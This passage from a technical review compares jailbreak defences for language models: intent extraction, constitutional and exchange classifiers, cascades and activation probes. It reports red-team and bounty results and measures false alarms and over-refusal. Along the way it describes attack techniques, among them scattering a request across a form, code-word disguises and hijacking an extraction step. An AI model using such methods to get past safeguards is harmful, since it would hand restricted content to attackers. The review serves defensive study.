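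The 98% figure counts every answer without a refusal phrase as a success. Xu and colleagues also had a judge score the answers for toxicity from 1 to 5, and the undefended answers to this attack averaged 3.18, so many were evidently harmful. The toxicity scores undermine another of their results. On Qwen3-Thinking, the fast report reduced the success rate from 82% to 20% for an attack that uses citations to lend authority to a request. But the average toxicity was already 1.00, the lowest possible score, before the defence was applied. The model was apparently giving safe answers without a stock refusal phrase, so the lower success rate shows almost no reduction in harm.

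Yeo and colleagues used a stricter standard, counting an attack as successful only if GPT-4.1 rated the answer 10 out of 10 for harmfulness. Their success rates therefore exclude answers that gave only partial help. Automated rewriting succeeded against GPT-4.1-mini for 98% of requests before INTENT-FT and 40% afterwards, but the average harm score afterwards was still 6.5 out of 10.

None of these experiments tested ordinary forms or programs as a separate category. The closest they came to documents was stories, citations and supposed teaching material, and many of the attacks still wrote the request out somewhere. The results are therefore good evidence that an extractor can separate a request from the text around it, but much weaker evidence that it can identify one implied only by a title and an empty column.

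### Harmless prompts and waiting time

SENTINEL's false alarm rate depends heavily on the type of prompt. On everyday questions, it stayed close to the 2.5% implied by the detector's threshold. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless questions that sound harmful, SENTINEL raised the refusal rate from 16% to 34% on Llama 2 and from 2% to 25% on Mistral. Chen and colleagues describe the rate as low compared with defences of similar strength, and Mistral refused 68% of these questions with one competing defence. A developer would still find 25% hard to accept in a product whose users often ask about medicine or security, especially since attacks are rare in ordinary use.

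The wording of the extraction instruction can make harmless prompts sound harmful. An earlier method, Intention Analysis, asks the model to identify a prompt's intention with attention to safety, ethics and legality, and then to answer. In the SAID experiments on Llama 2, this method achieved the lowest possible harm score, but the quality of answers to ordinary questions fell from 4.06 to 2.41 out of 5. SAID's neutral instruction kept quality at 4.00.

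In an example from Yeo and colleagues, a student asks how to "smash" an exam, and some defences either refuse or take the question to be about cheating. INTENT-FT correctly interprets "smash" as doing well. It was the only method tested that reduced refusals by both Llama and GPT-4.1-mini on a set of 250 such questions, probably because its training included many harmless prompts, for which the model learned to state the intent and then help.

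A restatement also leaves things out, which could cause false alarms. Suppose an employee of the bakery asks the assistant to complete a form for the bread recipe that the shop prints on its leaflets. If the extractor writes "The user wants one of the bakery's recipes", it omits the fact that makes the request acceptable, which is that the recipe is already public.

The overhead figures make the defences look somewhat better than they are. SAID's figure of 4% to 34% is a ratio of generation time per token, but SAID has to extract the intents and test each one before the answer can start. The delay before the first word may therefore be more noticeable than that figure suggests.

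SENTINEL stops early only when it detects an attack, so a harmless prompt with a long answer goes through all ten checks. For prompts of about 1,500 tokens, each check took about 0.43 seconds on average, so ten would add roughly four seconds. Chen and colleagues estimate the theoretical overhead at under 10% of generation time, assuming long answers.

### Checking a form field by field

A form is already divided into fields, so a filter can check each one separately instead of summarising the whole form. DataFilter, a prompt injection defence, handles structured data this way. The method suits prompt injection because an instruction planted in, for example, the "notes" field of a supplier's invoice is usually complete within that field. The filter can find it there without the rest of the invoice obscuring it, and can pass the prices and dates through unchanged.

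The kitchen form is a different problem because each of its fields is harmless alone. A filter that checks the fields separately passes them all, even if it judges each one correctly.

Checking every pair of fields would put the cake's name and the word "grams" in the same check, but the number of checks grows quickly. A form with 40 fields has 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs. If each pair had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, independent of the others, a harmless form of that size would have a 54% chance of at least one false alarm.

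Attaching the form's title and the relevant headings to each blank cell before checking it might work better. The filter would then receive something like "house cake, butter, grams: to be completed", which is close to a plain request. This adds no checks, but it depends on the form having clear headings, and a customer who designs the form can put the cake's name outside the title and headings. The method would need testing on real forms, including the many harmless ones that the bakery's staff fill in.

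### Misleading the extractor

An extractor is usually a language model, and the text it reads can mislead it. Xu and colleagues describe a request for help with identity theft that was presented as educational material. The fast guard labelled it safe, and the protected model then praised the user's work. One version of the agent flagged the request, which made the model more cautious, and another blocked it. This is a single chosen example, but it shows a general risk of written reports. A mistaken report could be worse than none, because it implies to the protected model that someone has already checked the request.

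The text can also take control of the extraction step. Chen and colleagues compared SENTINEL with Intention Analysis on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B. The two-step version of Intention Analysis, which makes separate calls for the analysis and the answer, let through 9% to 13% of attacks that used long role-play templates, while SENTINEL let through less than 1%. The two-step version did slightly better than SENTINEL on attacks that used nonsense strings or a few worked examples.

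In one published failure, the model was supposed to state only the intention in the first step, but it followed the jailbreak and wrote the harmful text there. The model then refused in the second step, but a system that shows users the extractor's output would already have leaked the text, so developers should keep that output hidden. SAID also relies on prompting the protected model to extract the intent, and its developers acknowledge that the model may fail to find it in a heavily disguised prompt. SENTINEL is less exposed to this problem because its extraction step compares activations and gives the model no instruction that the text could override.

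Accurately restating a harmful request doesn't guarantee that a model will refuse it. Yeo and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded against the original models and added to each a statement of its intent, written by an INTENT-FT model. This greatly reduced the success rate on Llama and GPT-4.1-mini but had a limited effect on Qwen, which they suggest is because Qwen's original safety training was weaker. Extraction can correct a model's failure to recognise a harmful request, but a model that recognises one and still doesn't refuse it needs a separate judge.

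### Attackers who know the defence

Tests on a fixed set of attack prompts can overstate how well a defence will hold up, because real attackers can adapt their prompts to it. RePD randomly replaces words in its instructions with similar ones to make adapting harder. Chen and colleagues did not test SAID against attackers who target its extraction or its test phrase, and list this as future work. Xu and colleagues reused the same attack sets with and without their reports.

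Yeo and colleagues gave INTENT-FT a harder test by running two search-based attacks directly against the fine-tuned models, so each new attempt could build on the defended model's earlier responses. The attack that rewrites the whole request succeeded for 19% of requests on Llama and 22% on Qwen, down from 88% and 99%. The attack that searches for extra tokens to add to a fixed template succeeded for 7% on Llama but 49% on Qwen, so the protection varies a good deal between models.

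The INTENT-FT paper also considers attackers who have the model's weights and can change its activations. The usual method of removing the refusal direction lost most of its effect on INTENT-FT models, but a more forceful version still produced many jailbreaks. That version also made the models less accurate on questions about hazardous knowledge, so some of the help an attacker got this way would be wrong. Llama's biology score, for example, fell from 70% to 61%.

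SENTINEL's developers gave the attacker full access to Vicuna 7B and let it optimise 20 extra positions in the prompt to make irrelevant words score higher than the words of the request. They measured the probability that a word from the request outscored an irrelevant one, where 0.5 means random guessing. This probability fell to between 0.14 and 0.32 when the attacker only forced the answer to begin agreeably, but the answers often drifted off the subject or became gibberish. When the attacker also forced the answer to stay on the subject, the probability rose to about 0.95 and SENTINEL could identify the request again. Attack success stayed between 3% and 7% in both cases.

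The dilemma is a good argument for comparing the prompt with the answer, but the test was narrower than "full access" suggests. The attacker optimised against the extraction step, but did not explicitly try to lower the refusal score that determines whether the answer is stopped. It also had to make the opening words either agreeable or openly harmful. The experiment didn't include answers with neutral openings, such as a completed form, which can begin with a title, a date and a row of headings that are on the subject but reveal nothing.

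## Classifiers that read the answer together with the prompt

The recipe appears only when the assistant starts to fill in the weights on the customer's kitchen form. An exchange classifier reads the answer along with the prompt, so it can catch a request that was too scattered or indirect for an intent filter to recognise.

### Why a fragmented request shows up in the answer

Suppose the customer splits the request across a form. The title is the name of the house cake, the rows list the ingredients, and the column headed "grams" is empty. The customer asks the assistant to fill in that column and return nothing else.

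| Classifier | What it reads | What that text contains |
|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | the form | a cake, some ingredients and an empty column |
| Output classifier | the answer | 300, 250, 180, 4 |
| Exchange classifier | both | house cake, flour, 300 grams, and so on |

An exchange classifier reads the prompt and the answer together, so it is the only one of the three classifiers whose input states the recipe. The input classifier has to predict what the pieces will add up to before they are combined, and the output classifier receives only four numbers that could refer to anything.

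This advantage is fairly general. The answer is useful to the customer only if they can work out the recipe from it, perhaps with the help of the prompt. A classifier that reads both has everything the customer got from that conversation, so in principle it can work out the recipe too, although it may be too small a model to do so, particularly if the answer is heavily disguised.

The argument also fails when the customer has information from outside the conversation. A competitor could ask about the flour today and the butter next week from another account. Each exchange would contain only one minor fact, so no classifier that judges exchanges one at a time could find the recipe.

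In the earlier comparison of six filters, Llama Guard missed most of the code-completion prompts but caught many of GPT-4o's answers to them. This is some evidence that harm can be easier to detect in the answer than in the prompt.

### The 2025 classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with separate classifiers for the prompt and the answer. Anthropic built it mainly to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and trained it in four steps.

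1. They wrote a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that says which content to permit and which to restrict.
2. A language model without refusal training generated prompts and answers for each rule.
3. They varied these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and adding known jailbreak techniques. Another model invented further attacks.
4. They fine-tuned one language model to judge prompts and another to judge answers, and included many harmless examples to limit false alarms.

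The bakery's constitution might restrict the ingredients and weights of the house cake but permit allergen lists and the recipes on the shop's leaflets. If the bakery decided to protect its bread recipe too, it would add a rule, generate new examples and retrain the classifier.

The output classifier gives a new score after every token. It estimates

P(y = 1 | t₁, ..., tₖ)

where t₁ to tₖ are the tokens so far and y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful. Suppose the score is 0.02 after the form's title, 0.05 after the headings, 0.30 after the weight of flour and 0.85 after the weight of butter. With a threshold of 0.5, the system stops the answer at the butter. By then the customer may already have seen the weight of flour, since the system can't take back text that it has shown.

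Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to red-team, or attack, a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten weapons-related questions. The attackers spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of them got the prototype to answer all ten questions in even half the detail an unguarded model gave.

The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so the developers trained a cheaper version. That version, whose test results Kumari cites, added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals on Anthropic's ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bounty programme on the first-generation system found one universal jailbreak.

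Further testing showed that attackers could get past the 2025 design by scattering a request through a prompt or disguising the answer, because neither classifier read the prompt and answer together.

### The exchange classifier

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, which works as follows.

1. The classifier judges the prompt alone, as an input classifier would.
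2. If the prompt passes, the guarded model starts to answer.
3. After each batch of new tokens, the classifier scores the answer so far together with the prompt.
4. If a score crosses the threshold, the system stops the answer.

The classifier stores its calculations on the prompt, so it doesn't have to process a long document again for every batch.

The developers used their standard input classifier to read the prompt and answer together, without extra training. They expected it to do better on scattered requests because models often reassemble the pieces in ways that resemble a cipher, which input classifiers already learn to block. A completed kitchen form wouldn't contain that clue because its rows are in plain language. The classifier would have to recognise the recipe itself, which is probably easier than recognising the blank form.

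The exchange classifier took about 50% more compute to run than the old pair of classifiers. The old pair used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 for prompts and a smaller model for answers, while the exchange classifier used Haiku 3.5 for both. This makes any improvement harder to interpret, because the classifier that judged answers became larger when it gained access to the prompt. An output classifier of the same size would have separated the effect of size from the effect of seeing the prompt, but Cunningham and colleagues don't report one.

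### The two-stage cascade

To reduce the cost, the developers put a cheaper classifier in front. This arrangement is called a cascade.

1. A small exchange classifier reads every exchange.
2. It sends anything suspicious to a larger exchange classifier and lets the rest through.
3. The larger classifier decides whether to stop the answer.

A false alarm at the first stage only sends the exchange to the second stage, which takes some extra computation but doesn't by itself cause a refusal. The developers could therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of their known attacks, even though this also flagged about 10% of all traffic. Only about 0.036% of production queries were refused.

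The average cost of checking an exchange is

C = c₁ + e × c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two classifiers and e is the share of traffic that the first one escalates. The small classifier cost about a third as much as the large one. Taking the large one's cost as 1, C is about 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43. The first stage makes up 77% of this, which matches the share that Cunningham and colleagues report.

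The cascade needed 5.4 times less computation than the single exchange classifier, but part of that saving came from newer models and more efficient software. The new second-stage classifier alone needed three times less computation than the old exchange classifier, so adding the first stage accounts for only the remaining factor of about 1.8.

The larger classifier can't catch attacks that the first stage doesn't escalate. If the first stage escalates 95% of attacks and the second catches 90% of those, the system catches 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%. Embedded requests are a particular concern because the smaller model has to detect something suspicious in them before the larger one reads any of the request. The first stage does have repeated chances to do this, since it keeps reading as the answer grows.

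According to the formula, eliminating escalations would save less than a quarter of the cascade's compute, whereas a first stage that used almost no compute would save most of it. The final system therefore uses an activation probe as its first stage and combines the probe's score with the larger classifier's at the second. It escalates about 5.5% of traffic, so the formula puts its compute at about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the cascade's 0.43, which agrees with the reduction the developers measured.

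### False alarms in production

The final system flagged 0.05% of production queries in a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026. The trial was a shadow deployment, which generally means that a system scores real traffic without acting on the scores.

Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the original classifiers, measured from the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the old system refused 0.073% of production queries, and the drop from that figure is about 32%. The final system also flagged slightly more traffic than the exchange classifier and the first cascade, which refused 0.038% and 0.036%. Most of the improvement over the 2025 figure therefore came from something other than the new architecture, perhaps better training data or different traffic.

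The 0.05% is the share of all queries that the system flagged, presumably including some harmful ones, although Anthropic calls it a refusal rate on harmless queries. If one query in 10,000 is harmful, as in the earlier filter example, four out of five flags would be wrong even if the system caught every harmful query.

### Red-teaming the four systems

Cunningham and colleagues paid outside attackers to find jailbreaks that worked on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Language models graded each answer against a list of expected details. An attack succeeded on a question if the answer included at least half as many of those details as an unguarded model's answer. An attack that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

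| System | Guarded model | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 |
| Final system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 |

The exchange classifier had less than half as many vulnerabilities per query as the old system. But two is a very small number. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would be expected to produce 13 × 226/695 = 4.2 vulnerabilities. If discoveries occur independently at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of finding two or fewer is

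e⁻⁴·²³ × (1 + 4.23 + 4.23²/2) ≈ 0.21

A system no better than the old one would therefore do this well about 20% of the time. This assumes that the old rate is known exactly, but that rate is based on only 13 discoveries. Allowing for that uncertainty raises the chance to about 25%.

The evidence that the cascade is harder to break than the old system is somewhat stronger. Attackers found five vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, when the old rate would predict 10.6. The chance of finding five or fewer at that rate is about 5%, or 11% after allowing for uncertainty in the old rate. Together, the three new systems had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were all as easy to break as the old system, attackers would find eight or fewer a little under 5% of the time, again allowing for that uncertainty. This is reasonable evidence that the new designs as a group are harder to break,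 but the data are too limited to rank them. The cascade's rate is almost identical to the exchange classifier's, but the latter is based on only two discoveries, so the similarity doesn't show that they are equally robust.

These calculations also assume that queries are comparable, which is doubtful. The final system received 198,000 queries in an estimated 1,736 hours, or nearly two a minute, so many were presumably automated or small variations on one idea. A few skilled people may have made most of the discoveries. To exclude people using the programme for other purposes, the count left out anyone whose queries the classifiers refused 5% of the time or less, so the number of queries counted depends partly on how readily each system refuses.

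The guarded models also differed. Cunningham and colleagues argue that this matters little because earlier work found that the whole system's robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. That is plausible, but a more capable model could be better at following complicated attacks, and a model with better safety training could refuse more of them. The comparison between the exchange classifier and the cascade avoids this problem because both guarded Opus 4.

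The developers also changed the bounty programme for the cascade and the final system. They replaced four of the eight questions, gave attackers the old questions with their grading criteria, and raised the maximum reward to $35,000. These changes probably made the attackers more effective. If so, the later systems are somewhat better than they appear from their counts.

The time it took to find attacks supports the same conclusion, although these figures also rest on few cases. Against the old system, attackers found four jailbreaks that got the model to answer all eight questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. They reported that these took an average of 27 hours to find. They found one such jailbreak against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours, and none against the cascade or the final system. The only high-risk vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours to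 find.

According to a footnote in the paper, experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty programme had found none in 569,000 queries, so that result was not good evidence that none existed. The same caution applies to the final system, which received about a third as many queries.

Some outside testers also have advantages that ordinary attackers lack. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government testers had direct access to classifier scores. An attacker with those scores can tell whether a failed attempt came close to passing the classifier, which makes the attack easier to improve.

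Anthropic says that no one has found a universal jailbreak for the final system, meaning one that gets answers to all eight questions. But another footnote in the paper defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of questions in a domain. By that definition, the vulnerability in the final system would arguably qualify, because it worked on at least six of the eight.

The attackers could use any method, and these counts don't separate requests embedded in ordinary documents, programs or forms from other attacks, so they don't give a catch rate for embedded requests. The results also concern weapons, a subject on which the classifiers were extensively trained, so a business that wrote its own constitution would need to run its own tests.

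### The loss of answer quality

An attack that gets past a classifier can still make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured this by testing Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. They used two attacks that both scattered the request and disguised the answer, and they let the model reason before choosing. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other.

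The questions have four options, so guessing would give 25%. The model's margin over guessing fell from 49.2 percentage points to 7.3 under the first attack, a loss of about 85%, and to 24 under the second, a loss of about half.

This kind of loss can be worse for an attacker who needs many correct details. If a recipe has ten weights, an attack might lower the chance that each is right from 98% to 90%. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole recipe is right falls from 82% to 35%. An attacker who doesn't know the recipe also can't easily tell which weights are wrong. Repeating the request and comparing the answers would help if the errors were random, but each repetition gives the classifier another chance to detect the attack.

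The experiment doesn't separate the loss caused by scattering the request from the loss caused by disguising the answer. Fu and colleagues found that GPT-oss-20b correctly combined nearly all harmless requests that had been split up, which suggests that scattering alone may reduce a capable model's accuracy only slightly. If disguise causes most of the loss, attackers must choose between a plain answer, which is more accurate but easy for an exchange classifier to read, and a disguised answer, which is less accurate.

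Ordinary forms are at the end of this trade-off where the answer is written plainly. The assistant fills in the kitchen form much as it would any other form, so there is little reason to expect the weights to be less accurate. The attacker loses less quality than with a disguise but relies more on the classifier failing to recognise the completed form.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that the difference between 32.3% and 49% suggests attackers could find methods that lose less quality. Newer models may also handle complicated instructions better than Opus 4 did, so these figures are a poor guide to how much protection quality loss provides today.

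### Classifiers in deployed models

Anthropic now uses the same general design against cyberattacks. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a probe that screens all traffic and sends whatever it flags to a separate language model. The system combines the verdicts of the probe and the model to decide whether to block the conversation. Anthropic trained these classifiers on harmful exchanges and on attacks from its automated red-teaming, and gave extra weight to long tasks in which a model acts over many steps.

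Three outside companies tested the Opus 5 safeguards on a set of example tasks. Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours and completed one task, using prompts that Anthropic doesn't expect to work on others. 10a Labs found no successful jailbreak in about 16 hours, and Gray Swan's automated attacker made 150 attempts at each task and completed none. These results are encouraging, but they involved far less manual effort than the 1,736 hours behind the January results.

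The same document reports Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 without the production classifiers. In several areas of harm, the model's failures were concentrated in requests presented as a mock-up, fiction or roleplay. A mock-up is close to what this report calls a host text, so the classifiers matter most in roughly the cases where the model's own refusals are weakest. Anthropic doesn't report how often the classifiers catch such cases.

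Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, calls jailbreaking the cyber safeguards "extremely difficult, though not impossible". On most interfaces, a flagged request goes to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 instead of being refused. Users whose harmless requests are flagged still get an answer, and an attacker gets no more cyber help than Opus 4.8 would give. Rerouting suits dangers that grow with a model's ability. It wouldn't protect the bakery, because a weaker assistant with the recipe in its instructions could fill in the form just as well.

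In the Fable 5.1 system, the probe escalates traffic it flags as related to cybersecurity. OpenAI described a similar design in its 2025 system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. As Cunningham and colleagues summarise it, a fast classifier first checks whether the content concerns a high-risk topic such as biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute then judges the content the first one selects. OpenAI may have changed the design since then. Checking the topic is simpler than judging harm and should be harder to mislead with an innocent-sounding purpose. But the check could miss a document that only implies its topic, and the second classifier would then never read it.

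These systems can block many harmless queries, as they did in biology. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and rerouted to a less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company later rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. The announcement doesn't give the share of traffic affected before or after, so the false alarm rate remains unknown. The blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 5* that safety classifiers for Opus 5 triggered on 5% of the capability benchmark FrontierBench, down from 42%.

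Anthropic's chemical and biological safeguards vary by model. According to its transparency page (Anthropic, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 have the safeguards it used for Opus 5. The more capable Opus 5.5 has broader ones, which also restrict some biology research that could be used for good or harm.

Even a very accurate classifier protects only the traffic it reads. During the 2025 red-teaming, an apparent universal jailbreak depended on a software error that let attackers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a much larger gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's biological-weapons classifiers had not run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026.

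## Detectors that read the model's internal activations

An exchange classifier has to infer separately what the completed kitchen form reveals, and it is usually a smaller model than the assistant that fills in the form. The assistant has already combined the cake's name with the ingredients and column headings in order to enter the right weight of butter. An activation probe can use the result with little extra computation.

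Reading activations could help most when the answer is disguised. Suppose the customer tells the assistant to write "sunshine" wherever the recipe has butter. A classifier that reads the text has to decode the answer. But the assistant's activations must link "sunshine" to butter in some way, or the assistant would enter the wrong weight. A probe can use this link only if it has been trained to detect it.

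There is some evidence that activations reflect what a text is about even without its telltale words. Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, ran abstracts from six scientific fields through 11 open models and checked whether a flat boundary could separate the activations for each pair of fields. In two of the models, they also masked the rarer words. Most pairs stayed largely separable up to a masking threshold of 50% to 60%, though computer science and electrical engineering began to overlap at 10%. This is encouraging for detecting harmful requests in forms, which can convey a request without alarming words, but the experiment did not test harmful content. It also did not test whether the boundaries would sort new abstracts correctly.

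### The linear probe

The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Cunningham and colleagues write it as

P(harmful | x₁, ..., xₜ) = σ(w · hₜ + b)

Here x₁ to xₜ are the tokens so far, hₜ is the list of activations at the latest token, and w is a list of weights of the same length. The values of w and the constant b come from training. The total inside the brackets is the logit, which can be any number. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the logit into a probability, so a logit of 0 becomes 0.5.

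The probe joins the activations from every layer into one long list. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, running the probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. An external classifier with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. The probe needs so few operations because it reuses activations that the guarded model computes anyway.

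Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on activations from Claude Sonnet 4, using about a quarter of their training exchanges. Adding more exchanges didn't improve the probe. The labels were scores from a text classifier they had fine-tuned from the same model.

### Averaging over neighbouring tokens

A probe that scores every token makes thousands of judgements about a long answer, and a single false spike could stop it. During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the logits of the m most recent tokens:

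z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + ... + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / m

Suppose m is 4 and the assistant is copying out a bread recipe from one of the shop's leaflets. Four tokens in a row have logits of −4, −4, 6 and −4, with the 6 perhaps caused by the word "house". Their average is −1.5, which gives a probability of 0.18. The 6 alone gives 0.998, which would stop this harmless answer at almost any threshold.

Averaging can also hide a short harmful passage. If the 6 came from the weight of butter in the kitchen form, the average would be just as low. With a window of 16 tokens and the same two values, at least seven tokens would have to score 6 to bring the average above 0, but a weight takes up only one or two tokens among units and cell borders.

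The real loss is probably smaller, because activations at later tokens carry information about earlier ones, so the logits may stay high after the butter has appeared. The developer can also choose a threshold below 0.5. In the published tests, windows of about 16 tokens worked best. Those tests involved attackers who wanted detailed technical answers, so a probe meant to protect a short secret might need a shorter window.

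In use, the probe replaces the window with an exponential moving average, in which tokens count for less the older they are. It then only needs to store one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores.

### Training with one label per exchange

Each training exchange has one label, but the probe must score every token. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same title and headings from the kitchen form. In one, the assistant then enters the weights, and in the other it writes "withheld" in every cell. The first is labelled "harmful" and the second "harmless". An ordinary loss, the measure of error that training reduces, counts every token equally and pushes the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout the shared opening.

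Cunningham and colleagues instead give most of the weight to the tokens with the highest logits:

L = Σ aₜ × ℓ(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), where aₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

The label y is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, and ℓ is the usual penalty for giving the correct label a low probability. Each token t gets a share aₜ of the weight, and the second sum runs over all tokens. The constant τ, which is set to 1, controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest logits.

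If the averaged logits at four points in an exchange are −3, −3, −1 and 4, the last point gets about 99% of the weight. The low scores for the opening then add almost nothing to the loss if the exchange is harmful, but if it is harmless, the 4 is a confident false alarm and the loss is large. This weighting suits a system that stops an answer at the first flag.

### What the probe adds to external classifiers

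The test set contained about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The training data contained no exchanges from these people. Cunningham and colleagues set each classifier's threshold so that the classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations.

The best probe had an attack success rate of about 1.4%. It did better than the smaller external classifier from the two-stage cascade and almost as well as the larger one, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests, which suggests it may react partly to the subject. The attacks were also a fixed set, so no one could adapt them to the probe.

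The researchers then removed parts of the design to see what each contributed. A probe with neither averaging nor the weighted loss missed the most attacks. Adding either one helped, and using both worked best. Two alternative losses that rely on the highest score so far did worse, as did probes that read fewer layers.

The probe was most useful when its score was averaged with an external classifier's. If the classifier gives the kitchen form a logit of −1 and the probe gives it 3, the average is 1, a probability of 0.73. The probe and the larger classifier together let through substantially fewer attacks than either did alone. Combining the two external classifiers helped only modestly.

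This is probably because the probe makes different mistakes. The two external classifiers ranked the attacks more similarly than the probe and the larger classifier did, even though the probe was trained on labels from a text classifier. Cunningham and colleagues chose the mixing weights using the same attacks on which they reported results, which favours the combinations. But equal weights worked almost as well for combining the probe with the larger classifier, so this probably matters little.

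They also used the probe to decide when to run the larger classifier. On the test attacks, this was more robust than running the larger classifier on everything, and it used about a hundredth of the compute. The share of traffic that the probe escalated in production implies a smaller saving, with compute falling to roughly an eighteenth.

### Latent Guard

Developers can also build a detector from far fewer examples. Zhao and colleagues used 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests to build Latent Guard, which judges a prompt before the model answers. It compares the activations at the last token of the request with the average for each group:

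D = average over all layers of [cos(h, c₁) − cos(h, c₀)]

At each layer, h is the list of activations, c₁ is the harmful average and c₀ is the harmless average. The cosine is 1 if two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Latent Guard flags the prompt if D is positive. If the kitchen form has an average similarity of 0.58 to the harmful group and 0.61 to the harmless group, D is 0.58 − 0.61 = −0.03, so Latent Guard does not flag the form.

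Zhao and colleagues compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3, an eight-billion-parameter guard model, on prompts that the guarded models had handled wrongly. Each cell below gives the figure for Latent Guard first, then the one for Llama Guard 3. The last column gives false alarms, and the others give the share of harmful prompts caught.

| Guarded model | Nonsense strings | Persuasive rewording | Fixed templates | Plain harmful requests that the model answered | Harmless requests that the model refused |
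|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% / 100% | 42% / 0% | 100% / 76% | 94% / 46% | 0% / 16% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91% / 99% | 65% / 7% | 100% / 50% | 59% / 37% | 22% / 50% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100% / 98% | 75% / 18% | 54% / 91% | 55% / 59% | 8% / 50% |

Persuasive rewording is the closest of these attacks to an embedded request because it changes how the request itself is phrased. Latent Guard's advantage is largest on these reworded prompts, but it still missed between a quarter and more than half of them. It also did much worse than Llama Guard 3 on fixed templates with Qwen2, so its strengths vary by model.

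The false alarm rates come from harmless prompts that sound harmful and that the guarded model had already refused. They show that activations can be used to correct some wrong refusals, but not how often Latent Guard would flag ordinary traffic. Models wrongly refuse few such prompts, so the samples may also be small.

Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of answered harmful requests. The models began to answer new harmful requests, but the harmfulness score for those requests hardly changed. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models could therefore keep using such a detector even after a customer has trained a model to stop refusing. The detector wouldn't help if attackers ran the model on their own computers, because they could leave it out.

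### Detectors that react to jailbreak language

Yin and colleagues built a training-free detector, meaning that they fitted no weights. It combines many model components whose activations differ between harmful and harmless prompts, not just the attention heads that attacks weaken or strengthen. Finding these components still requires labelled examples.

They tested it on existing safety benchmarks and describe it as competitive overall and strongly robust to attacks. Because the detector relies on signals the model already produces, this result supports their view that attacks often leave those signals in place. But an overall score can hide frequent false alarms on one type of harmless prompt. Some of the heads they studied also respond to the words of a jailbreak template, so a detector that uses those heads might partly detect jailbreak language instead of harm.

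This problem is easier to measure in the detector that Saglam and colleagues trained, because it sorts prompts into four classes: plain harmless, plain harmful, jailbreak-style harmless and jailbreak-style harmful. The examples came from WildJailbreak, a collection of about 260,000 prompts. The detector is a six-layer network with 13.9 million parameters, larger than a linear probe but much smaller than a guard model. It reads the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B just before the model writes its first token.

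The detector classified 94.06% of 4,210 test prompts correctly. The paper's introduction gives 96.7%, but the counts in its results support the lower figure. The detector's ROC-AUC for separating harmful from harmless prompts was 0.9813, so a randomly chosen harmful prompt would score higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 98% of the time.

The detector raised no false alarms on the 1,000 plain harmless prompts, whereas Llama itself refused 48 of them. But it labelled 55 of the 210 harmless jailbreak-style prompts as harmful, a false alarm rate of 26%. It missed none of the plain harmful prompts and 163 (8%) of the 2,000 harmful jailbreak-style ones. Developers whose customers often write fiction or roleplay would see many more false alarms than they would expect from its overall accuracy.

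Saglam and colleagues compared their detector with Llama's own refusals and with Llama Guard 3. The detector refused more of the harmful prompts than either and cut harmful responses by more than half. But the comparison favours the detector because its training and test prompts mostly came from the same collection. They also tested it on a separate benchmark, HarmBench, but used only its plain harmful requests.

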